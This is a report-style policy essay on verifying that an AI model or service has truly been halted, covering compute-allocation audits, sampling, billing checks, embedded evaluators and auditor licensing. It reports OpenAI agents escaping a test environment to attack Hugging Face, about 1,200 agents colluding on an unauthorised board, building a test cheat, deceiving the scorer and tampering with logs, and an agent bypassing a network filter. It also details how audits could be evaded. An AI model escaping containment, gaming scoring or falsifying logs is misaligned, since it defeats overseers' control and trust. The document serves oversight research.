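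Since then Nvidia has adopted some of what the regulator feared. Fleet Intelligence has no kill switch, and its code is open to inspection, so a Chinese engineer could check what the agent sends. But it reports on chips to an American company, and Nvidia now promotes it as a tool for American government audits. It is also no longer optional for foreign neoclouds. To prove a halt with this software, a Chinese developer would have to reveal how many chips it had, roughly where they were and how busy they were. Beijing might well forbid this.

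A Chinese rival would probably want an inspector of its own choosing rather than rely on Nvidia's evidence about an American developer, because Nvidia answers to American law and sells to the developer or the clouds that host it. Nvidia would also have no evidence about a Chinese service running on chips from Huawei, China's largest supplier of AI hardware. In April 2026 Huawei's cloud business began offering ready-made AI models in nine more countries, including Singapore, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Huawei, or someone it let in, would have to confirm a halt on that platform.

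## The 2026 proposal to audit AI companies' computing logs

Cloud providers and Nvidia can count chips and sometimes tell how busy they are, but they mostly can't tell which model is running on them. The developer can, because its own systems load the model and record who uses it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes turning those internal records into figures that outsiders could trust. Dean and Larsen, who published the paper with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, want to slow research on more capable AI. Companies would move chips from that research to other work, such as serving customers, and prove it with audited reports on how they divide their computing.

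### From a log entry to a published percentage

Each company would keep a database of all the computing it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). For a customer's request, the entry would record the account that sent it, the type of chip, the time, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the exchange. It would also include the text itself, except for customers with zero data retention. The entry for a research job would record its owner, code and datasets, and link to any jobs or AI agents that it started or that started it.

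The company then expresses its different chips in a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen concede that this category is hard to define precisely. The company also estimates how much computing sat idle.

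The company would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing it first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, then moving to a channel with real liability for false statements, such as financial filings. Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

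In the proposal's example, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's computing, serving customers 19%, safeguard classifiers 4%, other research 4% and idle machines 7%. The remaining 2% is customer traffic that the company also trains on. One caption includes this 2% in the 19%, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is counted separately.

Real companies may use more of their computing to serve users than this. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, 27% of it on serving paid use. The other 73% included the cost of serving free users, so the total share spent on serving users was higher than 27%.

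### Where a company could cheat

The diagram of the process marks seven possible attacks, five on the logging and two between the log and the published figures. Dean and Larsen worry most about the last two, external computing and misclassified capabilities research, partly because neither requires a company to lie explicitly.

External computing is work done on machines that the company's log doesn't cover. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), which appeared a week before the proposal, gives the example of a company using other companies' public models for its own AI research. Like Baker and colleagues, Lifland separates checking the computing an auditor can see from showing that no other computing exists. An audit can check the logged computing very well and still miss a whole data centre.

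A company can misclassify work without hiding any machines. Many projects improve both safety and capability, and a company near its limit has a reason to decide every doubtful case in its own favour. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are doing neither, so that a company doing either would at least have to lie.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to evade it. Executives might deceive the auditor, staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and teams might learn to make the numbers look good while changing little. Dean and Larsen expect legal liability to help, since a chief executive and board who could be caught lying would have the company check its own figures. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy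 pressure.

### A halt reverses the incentive

Under the proposal, a company would cheat by passing off research as an approved use of computing, such as serving customers. In a second example, the share of computing used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51% after the company moves computing away from research. An earlier post, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, considers requiring companies to use all their computing for inference.

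A company cheating on a halt would instead pass off service as research, which makes some of the proposed checks much less useful. For example, the 30 published descriptions cover only projects outside capabilities research. A company hiding research would list it among those projects, but a company hiding a service could list it as capabilities research, which is by far the largest category and has no published sample.

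The table applies the example to the invented developer with a million chips.

| Line in the disclosure | Share | Chips | How a halted model could hide there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 190,000 | Under the name of a model still on sale |
| Customer traffic used for training | 2% | 20,000 | As data collection for the next model |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 40,000 | As a monitor that checks for misuse |
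| Capabilities research | 64% | 640,000 | As a test or a job that generates training data |
| Other research | 4% | 40,000 | As a safety experiment |
| Idle | 7% | 70,000 | On machines reported as spare or switched off |

The published total for serving customers would not show whether a model had stopped either. If a developer stops one model and its customers switch to another, the total may stay at 19%. A verifier would need to see the total for customer requests to the halted model fall to zero. The proposed log contains this figure, because each customer request has a model field, but the example disclosure doesn't break the total down by model. Entries for research jobs have no model field, so a verifier of a halt would need the company to add one.

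Reporting every two weeks is also poorly suited to verifying a halt. The government suspended Fable 5 for 18 days. If each reporting period lasted 14 days and could start on any day, there was only a 5 in 14 chance that a whole period would have fallen within the suspension. Otherwise, every published figure covering the suspension would have combined days of normal service with days of no service. The auditor would have to use the times in the individual log entries.

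### How much service could fit inside a 6% error

Dean and Larsen give the 6% figure in a one-line summary and don't specify what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all of a company's computing, the hypothetical developer's auditor could be off by 60,000 chips, nearly a third of the 190,000 normally used to serve customers.

The 6% could instead be a percentage of each line, which would make the error on serving customers about 11,400 chips. But this reading doesn't work for a halt, because the company claims a figure of zero for the model, and 6% of zero is zero. A verifier therefore needs an error stated in chips or as a share of all computing.

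One halted model would usually account for only part of the 19%. The hypothetical developer's halted model, described earlier, needed 120,000 chips, so 60,000 would keep half of that service running. A less popular model that needed fewer than 60,000 chips could continue at full volume. Six percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 would have been over $500 million.

A service for a few favoured customers could be far smaller. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests that ran Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, on eight H100 chips. At that size, 60,000 chips could hold 7,500 copies. Reducing the error to 0.1% of all computing would still leave enough chips for 125 copies.

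Dean and Larsen can tolerate such an error because a little hidden research would speed up a company only slightly. But a claim that a model has stopped is false if even one hidden copy is still running. A percentage of total computing, however accurate, cannot show that a model has stopped everywhere, so the auditor has to look at individual log entries.

### Sampling by machine, customer and model

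An auditor can't examine every entry in a database that covers a million chips, so it has to sample them. If a hidden service makes up a fraction *f* of the entries, the chance that *n* random draws include it at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Suppose the developer hides the halted model among its research jobs, which use 680,000 chips, and the hidden service uses 6,800 of them, or 1%. Thirty random draws, weighted by computing, would have a 26% chance of including it, and 300 draws would have a 95% chance. If the service used eight chips, the auditor would need about 255,000 draws for a 95% chance. Random sampling of machines can therefore rule out a large hidden service but not a tiny one. The auditor also has to recognise the service, which may be hard if the developer has given it a convincing research label.

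Sampling by customer account is much more efficient, because a company that cheats on a halt will probably do so for particular customers. The auditor would sample accounts that used the model in the month before the halt, in proportion to their use. If the developer kept serving five large customers that had accounted for 10% of the traffic, 30 draws would include at least one of them 96% of the time. The auditor would check that customer's requests and bills from after the halt and ask the customer directly.

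This check works best when the halt is a surprise, as with Fable 5, because the company wrote the list of accounts before it had a reason to falsify it. The check would miss a customer who opened a new account after the halt or got access through a partner.

Sampling by model would test whether the log names the right models. The developer could record the halted model's answers under the name of a cheaper model that it still sells, so the auditor would sample requests logged under permitted models and check which model answered them. FlashProve, the prototype in those tests, could eventually do this check. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, which a verifier can check in under half a minute.

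According to Help Net Security, producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model, so no company could prove every answer. But if the auditor chose one request in 10,000, the proofs would add only about 0.7% to the computing needed to serve the model. The developer must not know in advance which requests the auditor will choose, or it could run the permitted model only for those.

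Anthropic's researchers built FlashProve with outside collaborators. Although the code is public, a developer checking a rival's halt might hesitate to rely on a tool that the rival had helped to write. The team also doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. Each proof covers only the request it was made for, so it can't reveal a request that was left out of the log.

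The log also allows some easier checks. Larger models usually need more computing for the same amount of text. If the entries for a small model recorded far more GPU-hours per word after the halt than before, the developer might be running the halted model under the small one's name. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, a misuse monitor's entry shows the same 41 million tokens (pieces of text) as a customer request. A developer that deleted the entries for a hidden service but forgot the monitor's would leave a mismatch. A careful developer could hide both signs, since it writes all the entries.

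Another proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, is designed to avoid relying on the company's log. Devices on the network cables would copy the traffic between servers, and the company would commit to signed fingerprints of its data. It would later have to produce the work behind random samples, and the company and the auditor would rerun that work in a shared environment to see whether the results matched. A company could still invent a plausible log, but it could not rewrite the log after learning what the auditor wanted to see.

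### Requests that leave no text

Zero data retention makes it harder to check that the log names the right model. The log would still show the account, the model's name, the time and the number of tokens, but the auditor couldn't rerun the prompt to see whether the named model would have produced the same answer.

If 40% of the invented developer's service used zero data retention, 76,000 of the 190,000 chips that serve customers would be processing text that nobody could check afterwards. That is more than the 60,000 chips in the 6% error. The customers most likely to want secret access to a halted model, such as large companies and government agencies, are also likely to have asked for zero data retention.

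The developer could produce proofs for randomly chosen requests while it still had the text, then delete the text as promised. It could also keep a fingerprint of each exchange, so that a customer with its own copy could show the auditor that the copy was genuine, but a customer with secret access wouldn't come forward. Failing that, the auditor could compare token counts with GPU-hours, which at least doesn't require reading confidential text.

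### Checking the log against other companies' books

Financial auditors check how much money a company has in the bank by asking the bank to reply to them directly and comparing its answer with the company's ledger. An auditor of computing logs could likewise get billing records directly from cloud providers and compare them with the AI company's logs.

Over two weeks, or 336 hours, the invented developer's million chips provide 336 million chip-hours. Cloud A bills it for 168 million and cloud B for 100.8 million. The 150,000 chips in its own data centres provide 50.4 million, and the 50,000 chips from the reseller provide 16.8 million. If the developer leaves the reseller out of its log, the logged total is 319.2 million. An auditor who asks only the two clouds and counts the chips in the developer's own buildings will get the same total, and so will not notice that 5% of the computing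 is missing.

The auditor could find the reseller by going through the developer's bank statements, which should show a payment to every company that rents it machines, and asking each unfamiliar supplier what it provided. This fails if someone else pays for the machines, such as an affiliate, an investor or a customer that runs the model on its own chips.

Bills also include hours when rented machines did nothing, so the log will match them only if it accounts for idle time. The company estimates this time itself, and could therefore hide a gap by calling the missing hours idle. The auditor should ask the cloud provider whether the machines were idle, which is much easier to measure than what a busy machine is doing. In Kimpson's experiment, idle chips looked so different from working ones that a monitor trained only on working chips raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time.

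The log may also leave out requests that customers send through a managed platform such as Bedrock, so the auditor would need matching figures from every cloud that resold the model.

A developer gets no computing bill for its own data centres, so the auditor would depend on purchase and delivery records and a count of the chips in the building. New American export rules may provide some outside evidence. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that a rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule exempts shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports them monthly. These reports would show whether an American developer had received chips in those countries that were missing from its log. They go to the government, so the developer would have to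 ask its exporters for copies.

A chip count also has a recent precedent. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over export controls, said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Hires US Law Firm to Audit GPUs*. Megaspeed chose the firm itself, so a sceptic might ask which buildings the lawyers were allowed to enter.

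A developer may also use a data centre that it doesn't formally own. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) discusses Meta's data centre project in Louisiana. Whether the project belonged on Meta's balance sheet depended on agreements that the public can't see. Meta's auditor, EY, read them and described its work in its audit report. An auditor of computing logs would need access to such agreements too, because the balance sheet could omit a site that the developer uses every day.

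Published totals are too imprecise to reveal the 6% error. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an invented price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $10 billion would buy 4 billion chip-hours. At $2.75 it would buy about 3.6 billion, or 9% less, so a 25-cent mistake about the price would change the estimate by more than the 6% error.

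AI companies also count revenue differently. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had put its annualised revenue at nearly $50 billion when a figure of about $70 billion was circulating. Investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to compare it with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners. The auditor would therefore need the bills themselves, in chip-hours, from the companies that issued them.

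### Replies to the proposal

The proposal appears to have drawn little detailed criticism in its first weeks. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the AI Futures Project's blog, they wrote that they had published quickly because the matter was urgent and were "not very confident in any given detail".

A reader of the AI Futures Project's earlier post objected that no American statute explicitly mentions the division of computing, training runs or limits on capability, so a government agency probably couldn't impose rules on them without a new law. This matters much more when a developer refuses an audit, since one that wants to prove a halt can let an auditor in voluntarily. The order against Fable 5 shows that the government can stop a service under existing powers, but those powers don't necessarily let it inspect every log.

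ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which credits the AI Futures Project's work on pacing, estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind. It concludes that limits on computing would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The article does not settle whether an auditor could catch a company that only pretended to slow down.

A more immediate problem is that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy, in the judgement of David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Halting one model is a smaller task, and matching bills to logs needs no new hardware. The closest case Lifland considers is a rule that delays a company's internal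 use of a new model. To verify compliance, he writes, an auditor would have to make sure that no internal job was running the restricted model, distinguish internal work from customers' work, and account for all the company's computing. An auditor checking a halted service would have the same tasks, except that no customer job could be running the model.

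## Evaluators inside laboratories and the licensing of auditors

An auditor can read a company's computing logs only if the company grants access. OpenAI and Anthropic both began granting access in the second half of 2026, largely because of an accident in July. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a controlled environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused parts of its work in the weeks after the attack and again in September, but no outsider appears to have confirmed either pause.

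### What OpenAI paused

The earlier pause had several parts, which ended at different times. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately stopped some inference on its research machines. Its *Path to Astra*, about its next flagship model, says it also paused certain training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

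The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

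| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Inference with frontier models on research machines, in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the July attack; OpenAI soon restored limited code execution, then cleared other work case by case |
| Certain frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning runs | Until 28 August |
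| Other training, evaluation and tool-using inference with the most capable models | From late September, until OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards |

Customers kept access to the models OpenAI had already released, so none of the August measures halted service. The September wording is less clear, because inference with tools could include answering a customer who asks ChatGPT to search the web, although the press took the statement to mean a pause in training. Anyone asked to confirm that pause would first have had to ask OpenAI what it covered.

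When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, a great many users noticed. OpenAI's pauses took place on its research machines, where only its staff and perhaps its computing suppliers could have noticed. Smaller training runs had resumed by the time the company announced the two-week pause, so a verifier arriving that day would have had to use records to check that they had stopped. The largest runs stayed on hold for another ten days, so a verifier could have observed their pause directly.

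*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". This notice did not amount to an inspection of the machines.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI did let outsiders investigate the attack itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined them under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the three worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They had two days at first, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

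In that time they found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed off from the others, had been exchanging messages on a board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents used the board to develop, within four hours, a cheat that worked throughout the hacking test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

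That last finding matters for halts because the previous proposals assume that only people at the company would falsify a log. If AI agents can alter records themselves, a log may be wrong even if every employee is honest. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

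The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read everything in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about 3,900 items a day, or eight a minute. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and warned in their report that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the output of the AI agents they used often lacked key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand.

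OpenAI also had some control over the scope and text. Greenblatt's count of agents covers 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as belonging to the incident, although Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can't see the redacted text to judge whether it mattered.

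The investigation didn't cover the pauses, which began after the last date in its scope. But it shows that a company can admit outsiders within weeks and let them publish embarrassing findings. A halt would in some ways be easier to investigate, because an investigator would mostly count requests and jobs and wouldn't need to work out why 1,200 agents behaved as they did.

METR later said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and automated searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane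 crash. The commenter thought the law should compel companies to grant that access if they wouldn't agree to it and the incident was severe enough.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called on each leading AI company to give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access (Amodei, 2026). These embedded evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training methods were producing systems that behave as intended. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

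Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He also said that slowing down did not mean halting model training, so he wasn't proposing a way to confirm that a model was off. Later steps in his plan involve competitors coordinating with each other, and he wanted the government to give them legal cover to do so. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match it.

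Anthropic reported its first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

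The publication terms are fairly strong. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. The terms followed some bargaining, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

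Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest.

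Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. A verifier of a halt would need the compute information most. An embedded evaluator could read this information and publish only a conclusion, like the auditor in the suggested cloud contract.

### OpenAI's pilots

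On 22 September OpenAI listed four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for a company to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A repair period makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit if they read about it before it was fixed. It would undermine an attestation that a model has been halted, because a company told that an evaluator had found the model running could switch it off before publication and then truthfully say it was off. A halt report would have to record the violation even after the company had ended it.

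OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors. The table sets their work beside METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, privileged information or model design |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | The alignment work covers the selected run only |
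| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which staff they may speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

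These terms fall well short of employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's willingness to agree to anything without being forced, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

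Missing staff messages would leave a serious gap in checking whether an AI service has stopped. Microsoft's Azure inquiry used staff correspondence as part of its evidence, and an evaluator looking for a secretly running model would want it too.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's protocols call this confirmation an attestation, which here means a statement by the company under examination. If an engineer told Apollo that a halted model was still answering requests from one partner, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the requests itself.

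Apollo kept the right to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which partly makes up for this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A rival that had stopped its own model would learn something from a report that OpenAI had refused to confirm its own staff's statements.

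### The part of a halt that only an insider can see

An embedded evaluator, who works in the developer's offices and on some of its systems, is much more likely than a cloud operator or chip maker to find out whether staff still use a halted model.

Anthropic has already promised what is in effect a short halt of one kind of internal use. In the second part of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, the company committed to wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

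Tech Trenches' personal newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody is watching the 14 days and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. It makes the same complaint about Anthropic's delay of its next training run "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Outsiders never saw the November date and won't see the day training starts.

METR's staff were inside Anthropic by mid-October and might have been able to check the delay. With access like that of the risk assessment teams, they could perhaps have compared the original plan with the machines' records. The newsletter also cites Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, which had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the newsletter's author accepts that Anthropic did move something but doubts the exact dates.

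METR's terms at Anthropic bar it from seeing customer data, so in a service halt it probably couldn't sample the accounts that had used the model beforehand. The ban might also cover counts of requests per model, depending on how the agreement defines customer data, so a halt agreement should explicitly allow such counts. The terms also bar METR from seeing the models' design, but this is less of a problem because comparing the fingerprints of weight files doesn't reveal the design.

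None of the arrangements at OpenAI comes as close to verifying that a service has stopped. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. This means looking at some records of that use, but to assess the models' behavior rather than to check whether a service is still running. METR will set its own priorities, but only within one training run, and a hidden service could be running on any other machine.

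### Who may call themselves an auditor

The companies have so far decided for themselves who is fit to evaluate them. Anthropic looks for expertise in testing frontier models and for independence, by which it means having no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic can change them at any time.

The widest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its own duty as obtaining independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

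In a blog post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI cites its November pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible, which shows how little the accord requires. If a six-week review of material that OpenAI approved in advance can count toward those commitments, the accord does not guarantee auditors enough access to say firmly whether a model has been halted. An auditor could also find excellent safety controls at a company that was still running a model it had promised to stop.

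Nvidia signed the accord, so it is a party to promises it might help verify. The accord would put it under an outside auditor too, which might make its evidence about other companies' chips a little easier to trust.

A California bill, Senate Bill 813, as amended in spring 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and developers. The attorney general would weigh each applicant's staff, its plan for reducing risk and its independence from the AI industry, and could later revoke the designation. A developer with a certified model would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, and losing that defence would be the main penalty for falling short. Certification would assess how carefully a developer guards against harm and would not confirm that an AI service has stopped.

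Assembly Bill 1405, in its 2025 form, takes a lighter approach. AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. A rival could then look up the auditor who signed a report on a halt. But registration doesn't test skill, and the bill would not require developers to have a halt audited.

Financial auditing shows how much more a licensing system can do. Accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, which inspects their work and can fine or bar them. American rules also stop these firms from owning shares in the companies they audit and from selling them certain other services. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, who stay in line mainly because a regulator can put them out of business.

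The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). They found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, and they propose a standard classification of access. An attestation could use such a classification to state in one line what the evaluator had been able to see.

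*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for federal legislation that include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. A statute would remove the main weakness of the present arrangements, which is that they depend on the goodwill of the company being examined.

### Chosen by the company, few in number and short of methods

The most common complaint is that the companies pick their own reviewers. Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to the reviewers' independence at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the reviewers' teams and sets different terms for each group. Goodfire is an awkward case. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, and he thinks its assignment looks much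 like contract work for OpenAI.

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, without asking for their approval. It sent them a draft a week ahead as notice, and made small edits for accuracy and added information in response to their comments. However, any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and participants could redact non-public information about themselves. METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

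A company's right to withdraw from an evaluation would weaken a halt report more than a study of risks, because the company could dismiss its evaluator just before restarting the model. Everyone relying on the evaluator should be told of the withdrawal at once, as they should when a cloud provider withdraws its attestations, and a rival that had promised to hold back could be released from that promise the same day.

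Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them, and expected that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was delighted by the news and hoped that other developers would follow.

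Krell's objection is strong against a general audit. Confirming that one named model has stopped takes much less reading, and six people with the right access could probably cover Anthropic's own platforms, though they would still need the clouds' figures for everything else. The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if the two companies agreed to halt on the same terms, each might rely on METR to confirm that the other had stopped. One team would then apply the same standard to both, but METR would also hold the secrets of two competitors, and an attacker could look for them in one place. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year, in one of which attackers stole a key to publicly available models. The loss was minor, but a company would consider it when deciding how much to show METR.

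Evaluators' methods also lag behind the systems they examine. Greenblatt admitted after the Hugging Face investigation that researchers lack good approaches for understanding what groups of AI agents are doing and why. A verifier of a halt can ignore the agents' motives but has to account for agents that launch other agents and jobs. A company might cut off its staff's access to a model while an automated process kept calling it, perhaps without the staff knowing. Searching for such calls is ordinary engineering if the records are complete, and the evaluator would want copies of those records that the agents could not edit.

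## The antitrust dispute over the September 2026 call to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI could break American antitrust law by agreeing to halt one model each, even if both did so and METR confirmed it to them. That law forbids most agreements between rivals to sell less, and anyone who helps rivals keep such an agreement may also be liable.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated part of this problem in his essay of 12 September 2026, where he proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development. He wrote that it would help for the government to mediate their talks "or at least enable" them. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

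According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the limits Amodei had in mind included limits on the computing used for training and on the use of AI to improve AI. He asked for a waiver for conversations, which would not clearly protect an agreement on either limit, so he asked for less than his plan seems to need. By 7 October, AI companies had gone further and approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

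OpenAI was less worried. Altman said the company did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was openly hostile to the idea. He said on 15 September that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He reasoned that regulation would keep new companies out while the exemption would let existing ones stop competing. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made much the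 same complaint.

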